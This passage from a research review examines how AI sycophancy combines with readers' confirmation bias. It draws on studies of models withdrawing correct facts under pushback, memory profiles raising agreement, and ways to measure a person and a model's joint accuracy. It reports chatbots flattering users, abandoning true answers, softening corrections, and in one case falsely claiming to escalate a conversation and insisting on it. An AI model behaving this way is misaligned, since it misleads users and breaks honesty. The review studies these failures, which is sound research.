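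| Mistaken endorsement | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The simulated user sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to believe, which matters for evaluations that rely on simulated users. Two Claude models were closer to real people in how much more they objected to challenges than to endorsements, but they objected too often overall.

Real users objected more often when a reply correctly contradicted them (19.3%) than when it falsely confirmed their views (12.2%). Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but so would unbiased reasoning by users who think their views are probably right and often can't tell which replies are mistaken.

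A language model decided which replies were correct, so it is uncertain how little the real users responded to correctness. A second model judged 144 of the challenges, and by its judgments real users pushed back against 13.8% of the correct ones and 26.6% of the mistaken ones. The challenges were also unusually explicit. In a random sample of 50 challenges, users pushed back only 8% to 10% of the time. These figures leave out people who stopped replying, which real users did slightly more often after a challenge.

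When a user disputes a fact that contradicts their belief, the fact has to pass the model's filter a second time. Suppose a chatbot says that a supplement doesn't treat the user's condition, and the user answers that it worked for a friend. The chatbot may then repeat the fact, soften it or withdraw it. Withdrawing it could be worse than never mentioning it, because the chatbot has then endorsed the user's objection.

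Huang's percentages imply that about 70% of the objections to challenges were to correct challenges, mainly because most challenges were correct. A model that gave in to every objection would therefore withdraw many more true statements than false ones.

Huang did not record what the chatbots did next, but Anthropic's analysis of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance gives some indication. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the rest. The difference may overstate the effect of pushback, because Anthropic's automatic grader counted abandoning a position when challenged as a sign of sycophancy, and that can't happen unless the user pushes back. People also pushed back most about relationships, where Claude may have been more sycophantic for other reasons, such as hearing only one side.

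A model is sometimes right to change its answer when a user challenges it, but test results differ on how often. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no new content made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that this depends on the length of the reply. Models that had room to finish reasoning corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned correct ones.

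A user's persistence may matter more than the quality of their evidence. In medical tests for *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave in to 2.0% of users who stated a false view once without evidence and 3.1% of those who cited several fake sources. Over several turns, the rates rose to 8.7% without evidence and 5.7% with fake sources. Fake sources may have been less effective over several turns because they gave the model something specific to reject.

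A chatbot can also stand by a false statement when the user is right to doubt it. When Brooks realised ChatGPT had misled him, he said OpenAI needed to know. According to Adler, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation internally, and insisted this was true when Brooks questioned it. A chatbot that simply agreed with its user would have dropped the claim, so this looks more like the self-influence in the 19 logs than like sycophancy.

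### What the chatbot remembers

Many chatbots keep a short profile of each user and use it in later conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such profiles using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, sending an average of 90 messages each.

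The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. Voters had again blamed the writer each time. The table shows how often a model's reply did not suggest that the writer had done anything wrong, and how that changed when the model also had a student's conversations or a profile summarising them.

| Model | No background | With the student's conversations (points) | With a profile (points) |
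|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three of the five models, the profile raised agreement much more than the conversations it summarised did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, so these models may have been responding to the instruction more than to anything about the student. Some of the effect has nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations of the same length raised agreement by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that a model can have a profile without becoming more agreeable.

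Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain policies on ten political topics, and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving a model the student's conversations did not significantly change the ratings by itself. Explanations moved towards the student's views only when the model could infer those views. On a four-point scale, explanations from a model that inferred them very accurately scored about a quarter to half a point higher than those from a model that could infer nothing. Readers would find this mirroring hard to notice, because an explanation can adopt their perspective without saying that they are right.

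These experiments concern the model's filter, since the students never asked for the advice and the researchers did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A test with simulated conversations suggests how the reader's filter could become involved. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) had simulated users express a misconception to a chatbot, then used three commercial memory systems to store notes for a later conversation. They counted how often a model that could answer a question correctly by itself switched to the answer that the misconception favoured.

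On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the full earlier conversation and between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from the memory systems. On science questions, the rates stayed below 4%. Bensal and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the notes, which tended to include what the user had said but leave out the context that corrected it.

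With one of the systems, Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was nearly the same whether the chatbot had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). But when the simulated user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%. If a user rejects a correction in one conversation, the notes for the next may therefore omit the correction but keep the mistaken belief, so that the user's confirmation bias helps determine which information the model uses.

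The analysis of the 19 logs could not detect this kind of influence because it resets every total to zero when a conversation ends. Yet some users in the logs worked hard to carry context from one conversation to the next. Moore and colleagues describe one who asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one new conversation after another.

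## Which disconfirming information reaches the final judgement

The user who pasted the same message into one new conversation after another made sure they got the same adviser each time. People can lose contrary information this way before a chatbot replies, by choosing whom to ask and how.

### Choosing whom to ask

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people consistently chose chatbots that agreed with their politics over chatbots that challenged them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found a more complicated pattern when they separated an adviser's conclusion from its reasons. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers answered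 each dilemma, and participants said which one they would ask about a similar decision. The table shows the advice for someone who values caring for others above achievement.

| Conclusion fits the person's values? | Reasons fit the person's values? | Example | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Go to the party, because being there shows you care | 31% |
| Yes | No | Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
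| No | Yes | Stay at home, because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative, provided it rests on values they share. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred conclusion from the questionnaire instead of asking what the person would do. Someone who values caring for others may still want to stay at home, and only one adviser recommended that. If everyone had picked an adviser who told them what they wanted to hear, the 40% would be the share of people whose preferred conclusion the researchers had inferred wrongly. The experiment also had no adviser whose conclusion and reasons both went against the person's values, and it did not measure whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

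The preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the advice first. No adviser was a clear favourite, and participants declined to consult any of them 12% of the time. This rate was higher among people with stronger values, at 17% for the third of participants with the strongest values and 5% for the third with the weakest.

People also decide which subjects to ask about. In the 30-task experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants were more likely to want a chat about tasks with a correct answer and less likely to want one about moral decisions. That probably helps with factual mistakes, but people may never hear an objection to choices they consider matters of conscience.

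### The wording of the question

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of how people's beliefs shape what they ask. In one study, people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they thought it was, and wrote a search term to find out more. The healthier they thought it was, the more their search term leaned towards benefits rather than risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they believed.

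Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned the wording of queries to measure its effect on beliefs. In one experiment, 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates then differed by about half a standard deviation, each in the direction of its query. In a similar experiment with Google, 52% of students who searched for the benefits of caffeine took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

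These experiments varied the question, not the model's sycophancy. A model might treat "nuclear energy is good" as the user's opinion, but "caffeine health risks" contains no opinion to agree with. An honest answer to a narrow question can therefore leave out most of the evidence against the reader's belief.

The loss is probably smaller in everyday use, because most questions are less one-sided than the ones Leung and Urminsky assigned. Across six topics, a rater judged that 9% to 34% of people's own search terms were one-sided. In another study, 751 people looked up caffeine on Google. Their earlier beliefs predicted their later ones with a coefficient of 0.64 when they used their own search terms, and 0.55 when they all used the same balanced term. The wording of the search accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Some of the remaining influence of earlier beliefs is presumably reasonable,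 since one search should not erase everything a person already knows.

Having people search a second time did not reduce the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups, but asking them beforehand to imagine how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs reduced it from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

A chatbot can give broader answers without any extra effort from the user. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot about age and mental ability in their own words. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer of about the same length that covered several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer had a more positive view afterward of how mental abilities change with age (3.98 versus 3.40), and they found the answer just as useful and relevant. But this difference in averages doesn't show that people relied less on their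 earlier beliefs or became more accurate. Leung and Urminsky also warn that broader results can expose some users to more misinformation, for example about where Barack Obama was born.

A biased search can still turn up a correction if corrections are common enough. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* found that searching online reduced belief in misinformation about Korean residents of Japan, even among participants told to confirm their view. The reduction was largest among those inclined to believe the misinformation. But searching also made people's feelings towards Koreans more negative, so a correction can change a belief without improving the related attitude.

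### What the model voices

The 30-task experiment provides a rare direct measure of the model's filter. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations, about seven per task, and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot mentioned in each conversation. Their regression implies the following averages:

| Share of listed considerations that the chatbot mentioned | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
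|---|---|---|
| Supporting the person's leaning | 40% | 45% |
| Opposing the person's leaning | 26% | 15% |

Even if readers had accepted every opposing consideration they heard, the survival rate could not have exceeded 26% with the ordinary chatbot or 15% with the more sycophantic one. (This counts all considerations equally, although some are trivial, such as that a task would be boring.)

The ordinary chatbot left out opposing considerations mostly because its replies were short. If it had mentioned the same number of considerations without favouring either side, it would have voiced about 33% of the opposing ones, so its slant lowered that share by only 7 points. The more sycophantic chatbot's slant lowered the share by about 15 points. Longer replies would probably include more objections without being more balanced. When Conlon and Schwardmann removed the instruction to be concise,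 the ordinary chatbot's first replies doubled in length, but the share of supporting considerations hardly changed.

The more sycophantic chatbot also stated fewer objective facts and gave the right answer less often on tasks that had one. Even after stating a fact, some models withdraw it when the user objects.

### Agreeable phrasing

A model can soften an objection without leaving it out. The voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues separates what the model argues from how agreeably it behaves. Participants who had sycophantic conversations felt that the model agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not move detectably more or less than other participants' did.

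That analysis could easily have missed an effect. It estimated whether sycophancy moved opinions in one direction on a scale from "not far enough" to "too far". If an agreeable manner makes any argument more persuasive, it would move opinions toward "too far" when the model argued that feminism had gone too far and toward "not far enough" when it argued the opposite, and the two effects could cancel out. The margin of error was also about half a point either way on the 11-point scale, which is larger than the 0.37-point shift in opinions when the model had no assigned position.

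Conlon and Schwardmann tested more directly whether praise makes people more receptive to criticism. They found no sign that opposing arguments or facts had more influence in conversations with more supporting arguments. However, supporting arguments are not the same as compliments, and this result was also a correlation. It conflicts with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. The results may differ because a chatbot that is trying to persuade someone uses flattery only when it helps, while an ordinary chatbot praises everyone.

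Evasion may matter more than politeness. When Frantzi and colleagues' model argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the stated reasons of 92% of the people who agreed but only 24% of those who disagreed. It also hedged in 89% of these conversations and changed the subject in 55%. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the reasons of 83% of those who disagreed, and it moved opinions by 0.96 points, compared with 0.38 when it argued the opposite. The quality of the arguments available to each side may explain the difference, but people also have little cause to give up reasons that the model hasn't addressed.

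Manner and content are also hard to separate in practice. Most models correctly dismiss the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack. In an example from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warmer model might instead call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack. The warmer tone has removed the correction, so the reader never gets the chance to accept or reject it.

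### How readers weigh an objection

Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Confirmation Bias in the Utilization of Others’ Opinion Strength*, studied how people use an objection after hearing it, though the objection appeared to come from another person, not an AI. Participants judged whether the asking price of a house was higher or lower than a given figure, and bet between 1 and 60 cents on their answer. Later, in a brain scanner, they saw what they were told was another participant's answer and bet for the same house. A computer had generated these responses, which agreed with the participant half the time. Participants could then change their own bet but not their answer.

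The 31 people in the analysis raised their bets by an average of 7.9 cents when their partner agreed with them and lowered them by an average of 3.6 cents when their partner disagreed. On a question with two possible answers, an equally reliable partner's opinion should change an unbiased person's log-odds by the same amount in either direction. The smaller response to disagreement is therefore better evidence of confirmation bias than the confidence ratings in the self-diagnosis experiment, which had three possible answers.

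The size of the partner's bet showed how sure the partner was. A larger bet led participants to bet more when the partner agreed with them (a partial correlation of 0.26), but made almost no difference when the partner disagreed (0.05, which could be chance). Participants remembered the partner's bets equally well in both cases, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. Kappes and colleagues suspect that people dismiss a disagreeing opinion as wrong, which makes its strength irrelevant.

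If people treat chatbots the same way, a strong objection may change their minds little more than a weak one. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a contract clause is enforceable, and a chatbot whose stated confidence is reliable says that it isn't. If its stated confidence is 60%, the reader should drop to 73%. If it is 95%, the reader should drop to 17%. A reader who treats both objections as weak would drop to 73% in both cases. The bias would therefore waste the most information when the chatbot's objection is strongest.

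Softening an objection would then also do less harm than it seems to, as long as the reader still recognises it as an objection. A model that replaced "this is wrong" with "this may be wrong" would have almost as much influence on a reader who gives both the same weight.

The result may not apply fully to AI advice. Participants could not change their answers, and Kappes and colleagues chose this design because commitment makes confirmation bias stronger. In an earlier experiment they mention, people could reverse their decisions and received visual evidence instead of someone's opinion, and confirmation bias did not appear. The partner's bets were also usually within about 20 cents of the participant's own, although the same pattern appeared in a 17-person pilot with a much wider range.

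More importantly, the partner gave no reasons, whereas Jones and colleagues' chatbot gave them. The chatbot persuaded the people it contradicted far more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Readers therefore seem to respond to the quality of a contrary argument, even if they ignore the confidence attached to a contrary opinion.

### Which kinds of content get through

None of these experiments tracked individual pieces of contrary information through both the AI's sycophancy and the reader's confirmation bias. Some measured how a particular kind of content affected readers, while in others we can only infer the effect.

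| Kind of contrary content | Closest evidence | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | Validating and questioning chatbots led to different attitudes only when they gave facts (Rathje and colleagues) | Partly measured, by comparing whole conversations with and without facts |
| A number near the right answer | Choices converged more when the chatbot mentioned one (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Inferred from a correlation |
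| Counterarguments | Opinions moved towards the position the researchers gave the model (Frantzi and colleagues) | Measured for whole conversations, but not for single arguments |
| A flat contrary verdict | People lowered their bets less after disagreement than they raised them after agreement (Kappes and colleagues) | Measured, with a supposed human partner |
| Hedged caveats | One-sided answers changed beliefs even though they mentioned the other side (Leung and Urminsky) | Inferred, because there was no version without caveats |

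The evidence is strongest for counterarguments. When the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, people who initially disagreed moved further towards that view than people who initially agreed. The effect grew by about a quarter of a point for every point of initial disagreement. This may be partly because people who already agreed had less room to move on the scale, but readers who dismissed contrary arguments would not have moved at all.

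An AI seems less persuasive when it only states an answer than when it argues for it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people gave up a confident answer much less often when the AI only told them which answer was correct than when they had a conversation with it. The comparison doesn't show which part of the conversation mattered, since a conversation also gave the AI several attempts to persuade them.

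A contrary number is hard to misread as support. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study moved about halfway towards an AI's estimate even when it was far from their own. That shift measures how much readers use a contrary number, whether or not the number is right. In the 30-task experiment, by contrast, the chatbot may have mentioned a number near the right answer mainly when the participant had explained the problem well and would have done better anyway.

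Caveats probably affect the final judgement least, but the evidence is indirect. If caveats had balanced ChatGPT's answers, the gap in beliefs after opposite queries should have been much smaller with ChatGPT than with Google. It was smaller for nuclear energy (0.50 standard deviations against 1.39), but about the same for gas prices and larger for crime rates. The gaps might have been even larger without the caveats. To measure this, researchers would have to remove the caveats from some answers and leave everything else unchanged.

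Facts that change people's opinions may not change their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. The chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers, and participants found them more convincing, yet donations did not differ between the groups. The facts may not have been relevant to how much to give. Or generous people may have given less and reluctant people more, as in the 30-task experiment, leaving the average unchanged.

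### Objections that are false

Ideally, readers would accept useful corrections and reject false objections. In Kappes and colleagues' study, participants lowered their bets by about the same amount whether the partner who disagreed with them was right (3.6 cents) or wrong (3.5 cents). They had little chance of telling the two apart, because they were right only 52% of the time themselves and a bare opinion gave them nothing to check.

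People did better when they heard reasons, but they still accepted many mistaken contradictions. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 81% of correct contradictions and 48% of mistaken ones. At those rates, hearing contradictions would fix more answers than it spoiled if at least 37% of the contradictions were correct. A current model would easily exceed 37% on most factual questions.

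Looking up a factual objection doesn't always help readers judge it, even though checkable facts should in principle be the easiest kind of objection to judge. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports a study in which searching online made people 7.2 percentage points more likely to rate a true news story as true, but also 5.7 points more likely to rate a false or misleading one as true. Someone with a correct belief who looks up a chatbot's false objection to it may therefore come away believing the objection.

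## How to measure the error of the pair

A model's objections do more good than harm if they change more of readers' answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A test of the model alone can't measure either number, because it involves no reader whose answer could change.

Most sycophancy tests are of this kind. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) sorted them into five types. Researchers tell the model the user's identity and opinions, ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, put misleading keywords in the question, pair an image with a false description, or have a second model judge the replies. None of the studies in the review measured how people perceive sycophantic replies. Only one used human raters, who judged the model's general performance.

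Measuring users' perception of sycophancy, as Batzner and colleagues recommend, would not give the pair's error either. Most students in Bo and colleagues' programming experiment did not notice which chatbot was sycophantic, yet they got much worse results with it.

Newer benchmarks have more realistic conversations but still no human reader. Pulipaka and colleagues use one model as the user and another as the judge. In validation, the judge's scores matched human ratings more closely than the human raters matched each other (an agreement score of 0.75 against 0.60). The judge may therefore detect sycophantic replies about as well as people do, but its scores don't measure whether a reader would believe those replies.

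A medical study suggests that the model's results may not predict the pair's, though it does not concern sycophancy in particular. Models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, according to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues), which tested whether the models could help members of the public identify medical conditions. According to Nature Asia (2026), people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the model sometimes misled them. The researchers concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated conversations fail to predict such problems.

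### Approval is a poor substitute

User ratings are easy to collect, but they may favour the less accurate chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the baseline had no special instructions. They ran all four on standard benchmarks and then randomly assigned people to them in two studies. In one, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. In the other, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written.

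| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: correct answers after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Benchmark: took both sides of the same quarrel | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Discussions that changed the person's opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions that lowered the person's confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
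| Average improvement in the emails (0–5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points less respectful than the baseline, 0.64 points less satisfying and 0.52 points less trustworthy. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly differently from the baseline. A developer who relied on these ratings would therefore choose the baseline over the objective version, and would have little reason to choose the baseline over a sycophantic version that gave up nearly every correct answer under pressure.

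It is unclear what people disliked about the objective version. The instructions changed its tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have objected to its tone more than to being contradicted.

The benchmark scores did not predict people's results well. The four versions did not differ detectably in how often opinions changed or in the quality of the final emails. This doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless, since the email task was fairly easy and the policy questions have no agreed answer. Counting every change of opinion also combines people who became more extreme with people who became less so, and would miss a difference between versions in how often each happened. Opinions moved away from neutral in 19.0% of discussions with the objective version and in 26% to 28% with the others, though Naveed and Fain do not report a significance test for that difference.

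### Two models and their readers

Questions with a checkable answer allow a more direct measure. Suppose 200 people decide whether a contract clause is enforceable, and half are wrong at first. They then consult a model. Half the people it contradicts switch to its answer, whether or not that answer is right, and the people it agrees with keep theirs. Another 200 people do the same with a second, more sycophantic model.

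| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People wrong at the start whom the model contradicts | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| People right at the start whom the model contradicts | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 40 | 20 |
| Right answers lost | 5 | 0 |
| People right at the end | 135 | 120 |
| People wrong at the end | 65 | 80 |
| Of these, wrong from the start with the model's agreement | 20 | 60 |

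Let *W* and *R* be the numbers of people wrong and right at the start, *C* the number corrected and *L* the number who lose a right answer. Let *F* be the number who start wrong, hear the model agree and stay wrong. Then

$$\text{correction rate}=\frac{C}{W}\qquad\text{right answers lost}=\frac{L}{R}\qquad\text{false-confirmation share}=\frac{F}{W-C+L}$$

The correction rate is 40% with model A and 20% with model B. With model A, 5% of right answers become wrong, and with model B none do. The false-confirmation share is the share of final errors in which the model had agreed with a person who was already wrong. It is 31% for A and 75% for B.

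Model A gives the better result here, but that depends on what share of people start out wrong. If only 10% did and the rates stayed the same, 89.5% would end up right with model A and 92% with model B. The two models tie when 20% start out wrong. An experimenter can change which model does better by choosing easier or harder questions. If a study reports both the correction rate and the rate at which right answers are lost, readers can work out the result for their own situation.

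The false-confirmation share can help identify a remedy. Most of model B's remaining errors come from people who never heard an objection, so model B should object more often. With model A, 40 of the 65 errors come from people who heard a correct objection and rejected it. But the share can rise when the pair improves. If model A's readers accepted every correct objection and rejected every false one, only 20 errors would remain, all of them false confirmations. The number of false confirmations should therefore appear next to the share. Some false confirmations would occur even without sycophancy, because an impartial model can make the same mistake as the person.

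The usual measures of reliance on AI can miss this difference between the models. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Ten used a pair of scores: the share of people who switch when they are wrong and the AI is right, and the share who keep their answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. Neither score covers cases where both are wrong.

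| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong people who accept a correct objection | 50% | 50% |
| Right people who reject a false objection | 50% | No cases |
| People who end up right when the advice is correct | 76% of 170 | 86% of 140 |
| People who end up right when the advice is wrong | 17% of 30 | 0% of 60 |

The first two rows show no difference between the models, because the readers respond to objections the same way. The third makes the sycophantic model look better, because much of its correct advice goes to people who already had the right answer. Only the last row shows the problem, but it counts people the model misled together with people who were already wrong.

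When measuring reliance, it makes sense to leave out cases of agreement because, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, someone who gives the same answer as the AI may have relied on it or may have trusted their own judgement. But if that answer is wrong, it is an error by the pair in either case.

### Changes in confidence

An evaluation should also compare people's average confidence with their accuracy, before and after the advice. Suppose everyone in the example starts 60% sure of their answer. People the model agrees with become 80% sure, and people it contradicts end up 60% sure of whichever answer they choose.

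At the start, average confidence is 10 points higher than accuracy. After advice from model A, average confidence is 71% and accuracy is 67.5%, so the gap shrinks to 3.5 points. Model B also raises accuracy, to 60%, but it raises confidence to 76%, so the gap widens to 16 points and people become more overconfident.

Being 80% sure is reasonable for the people model A agrees with, because 82% of them are right. The people model B agrees with are just as sure, but only 62.5% of them are right. An average over everyone could hide this overconfidence if underconfidence in another group cancelled it, so a study should also compare confidence with accuracy separately for people who heard agreement and people who heard an objection.

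Measuring confidence after each part of the advice also helps. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and showed them first an AI's answer and then an explanation. The answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed confidence. The explanation raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%). A single measurement at the end would have shown only that people became more accurate and more confident.

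### Does the pair beat its better member?

Research on human-AI teams often sets a higher standard, called complementarity, which requires the pair to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and updated that review in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). In the original 106, pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better member by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the breakdown, in which pairs beat the person by 0.46 when the person was the better member but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

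The update covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The second figure is less certain because it comes from 171 comparisons, while the first comes from 1,955. There were fewer comparisons for the second because most experiments didn't include a test of the AI alone.

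"The AI by itself" is ambiguous for a sycophantic model, because the model's advice depends on whether it has been shown the person's answer. In the example, model A's advice is correct for 85% of people and model B's for 70%. Suppose model B's advice would also be correct for 85% if it weren't shown their answers. Model B and the person together are correct 60% of the time, 25 points below that figure. Showing the model the person's answer accounts for 15 of those points, and people rejecting correct advice accounts for the other 10. An evaluation that recorded only the model's advice to users would miss the 15-point loss.

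A sycophantic model also leaves the person little to contribute. In a mathematical analysis, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) finds that complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. In the example, the correlation between people's first errors and the model's is 0.14 for model A and 0.65 for model B. Ten people are right where model A is wrong, so if people always chose correctly between their first answer and the model's, they would get 180 of 200 answers right. Everyone whom model B advises wrongly was already wrong, so with model B they could get at most 140 right, which they would also get by always following the model.

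Even without sycophancy, people often add little to a model's answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people, who answered separately. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The best method for choosing between their answers was right on 69.3%.

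Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, to the questions it was least confident about. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The answers therefore seem to have helped mainly by giving people correct ones to copy.

One of Cohen and colleagues' experiments had a better outcome. It used logic questions chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right exactly 60% of the time. People who saw the model's answers and explanations got 72.5% right overall, with 89.2% right when the model was right and 47.5% when it was wrong. If those last two rates stayed the same, the pair would stop beating the model once the model was more than about 81% accurate. With a 90% accurate model, the pair would reach only 85%.

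That calculation is possible because Cohen and colleagues report results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Overall accuracy would not be enough because, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out, a pair can improve because the person accepts more correct advice or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect. But people in the logic experiment gave only a final answer, so the results don't show how many of those who failed to correct the model had been wrong before they saw its advice.

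### An experiment on both biases

A full evaluation would begin by asking people privately for their answer and their confidence in it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer. Researchers need this answer to calculate the correction rate. They can also use it, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes, to calculate how well someone would do by combining their own prediction and the AI's in the best possible way, then compare the real pair's performance with that.

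The researchers would next assign people at random to a sycophantic model, a neutral model or no advice. Comparing the groups separates the effect of consulting a model from the effect of its sycophancy. People without advice should also answer twice, because some correct themselves on a second look. If 10% of the people who start wrong would correct themselves without advice, model B's advice accounts for only half of its 20% correction rate.

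The researchers could create the neutral version by using the same model and removing the reader's opinion from its input, so that both versions have the same knowledge. But readers reveal their opinions as they talk, so the conversation would need a standard opening question or a second model to edit the reader's messages. Readers may also mistake a neutral reply for approval, so the researchers should ask them which side they thought the model was on.

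The experiment also needs to vary the reader's bias separately, for example by having some people bring their own answer and others a stranger's. In the closest existing experiment, von Felten and colleagues studied a different pair of biases. The human bias was base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how rare a disease is. They asked 46 people to diagnose a cold, influenza or dengue fever from lists of symptoms, with help from two AI tools, one trained on balanced data and the other mostly on dengue cases. They showed equal numbers of correct and incorrect recommendations from each tool, so that only the kind of error differed.

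People's odds of choosing dengue over a cold were about twice as high after advice from the skewed tool as after advice from the balanced one. Over time, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the two biases reinforcing each other. But a tool that recommends dengue too often would also mislead people without base-rate neglect if they followed it. The researchers measured the human bias by the same dengue diagnoses that the tool influenced, so they could not separate that bias from the tool's influence.

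To measure the survival rate, researchers also need to know which contrary information was available. They could adapt the hidden-profile task, a classic experiment on group decisions that *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes. Each group member receives a different list of facts about the options, and the members have to share these facts to choose well. Researchers could similarly give the model a fixed file of facts. They could then have a second model record which facts the first one mentions, as Conlon and Schwardmann did for the 10,019 conversations in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

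Asking readers afterwards which facts they remember would show what they noticed, but people can remember an objection and still ignore it. To measure whether they use a fact, the researchers could withhold it from the model for a random half of readers and compare final answers. If *n* contrary facts are available, the model mentions fact *i* with probability *v<sub>i</sub>*, and hearing it moves the reader *u<sub>i</sub>* times as far as it would move an unbiased reader, then

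$$\text{survival rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,u_i$$

Multiplying the average rate at which the model mentions objections by the average weight readers give them can produce the wrong survival rate. Suppose the model mentions a weak objection 60% of the time and a strong one 20% of the time, and readers give them 20% and 80% of their proper weight, respectively. The averages are 40% and 50%, and their product is 20%. The actual survival rate is 14%, because the model tends to omit the objection that readers would take more seriously.

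Finally, people should answer again some weeks later without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the experiments in their review do not establish longer-term effects such as learning. The growing number of dengue diagnoses people made before seeing advice suggests that a model's bias can affect judgements they make without its help. The effect of a correction might also fade while the confidence gained from agreement remains.

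### Difficulties

Asking people for a first answer may commit them to it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier research in which asking for a first answer made people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI, but also made experts less likely to use advice from a more accurate AI. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people made better use of others' estimates when they suspended their own judgement.

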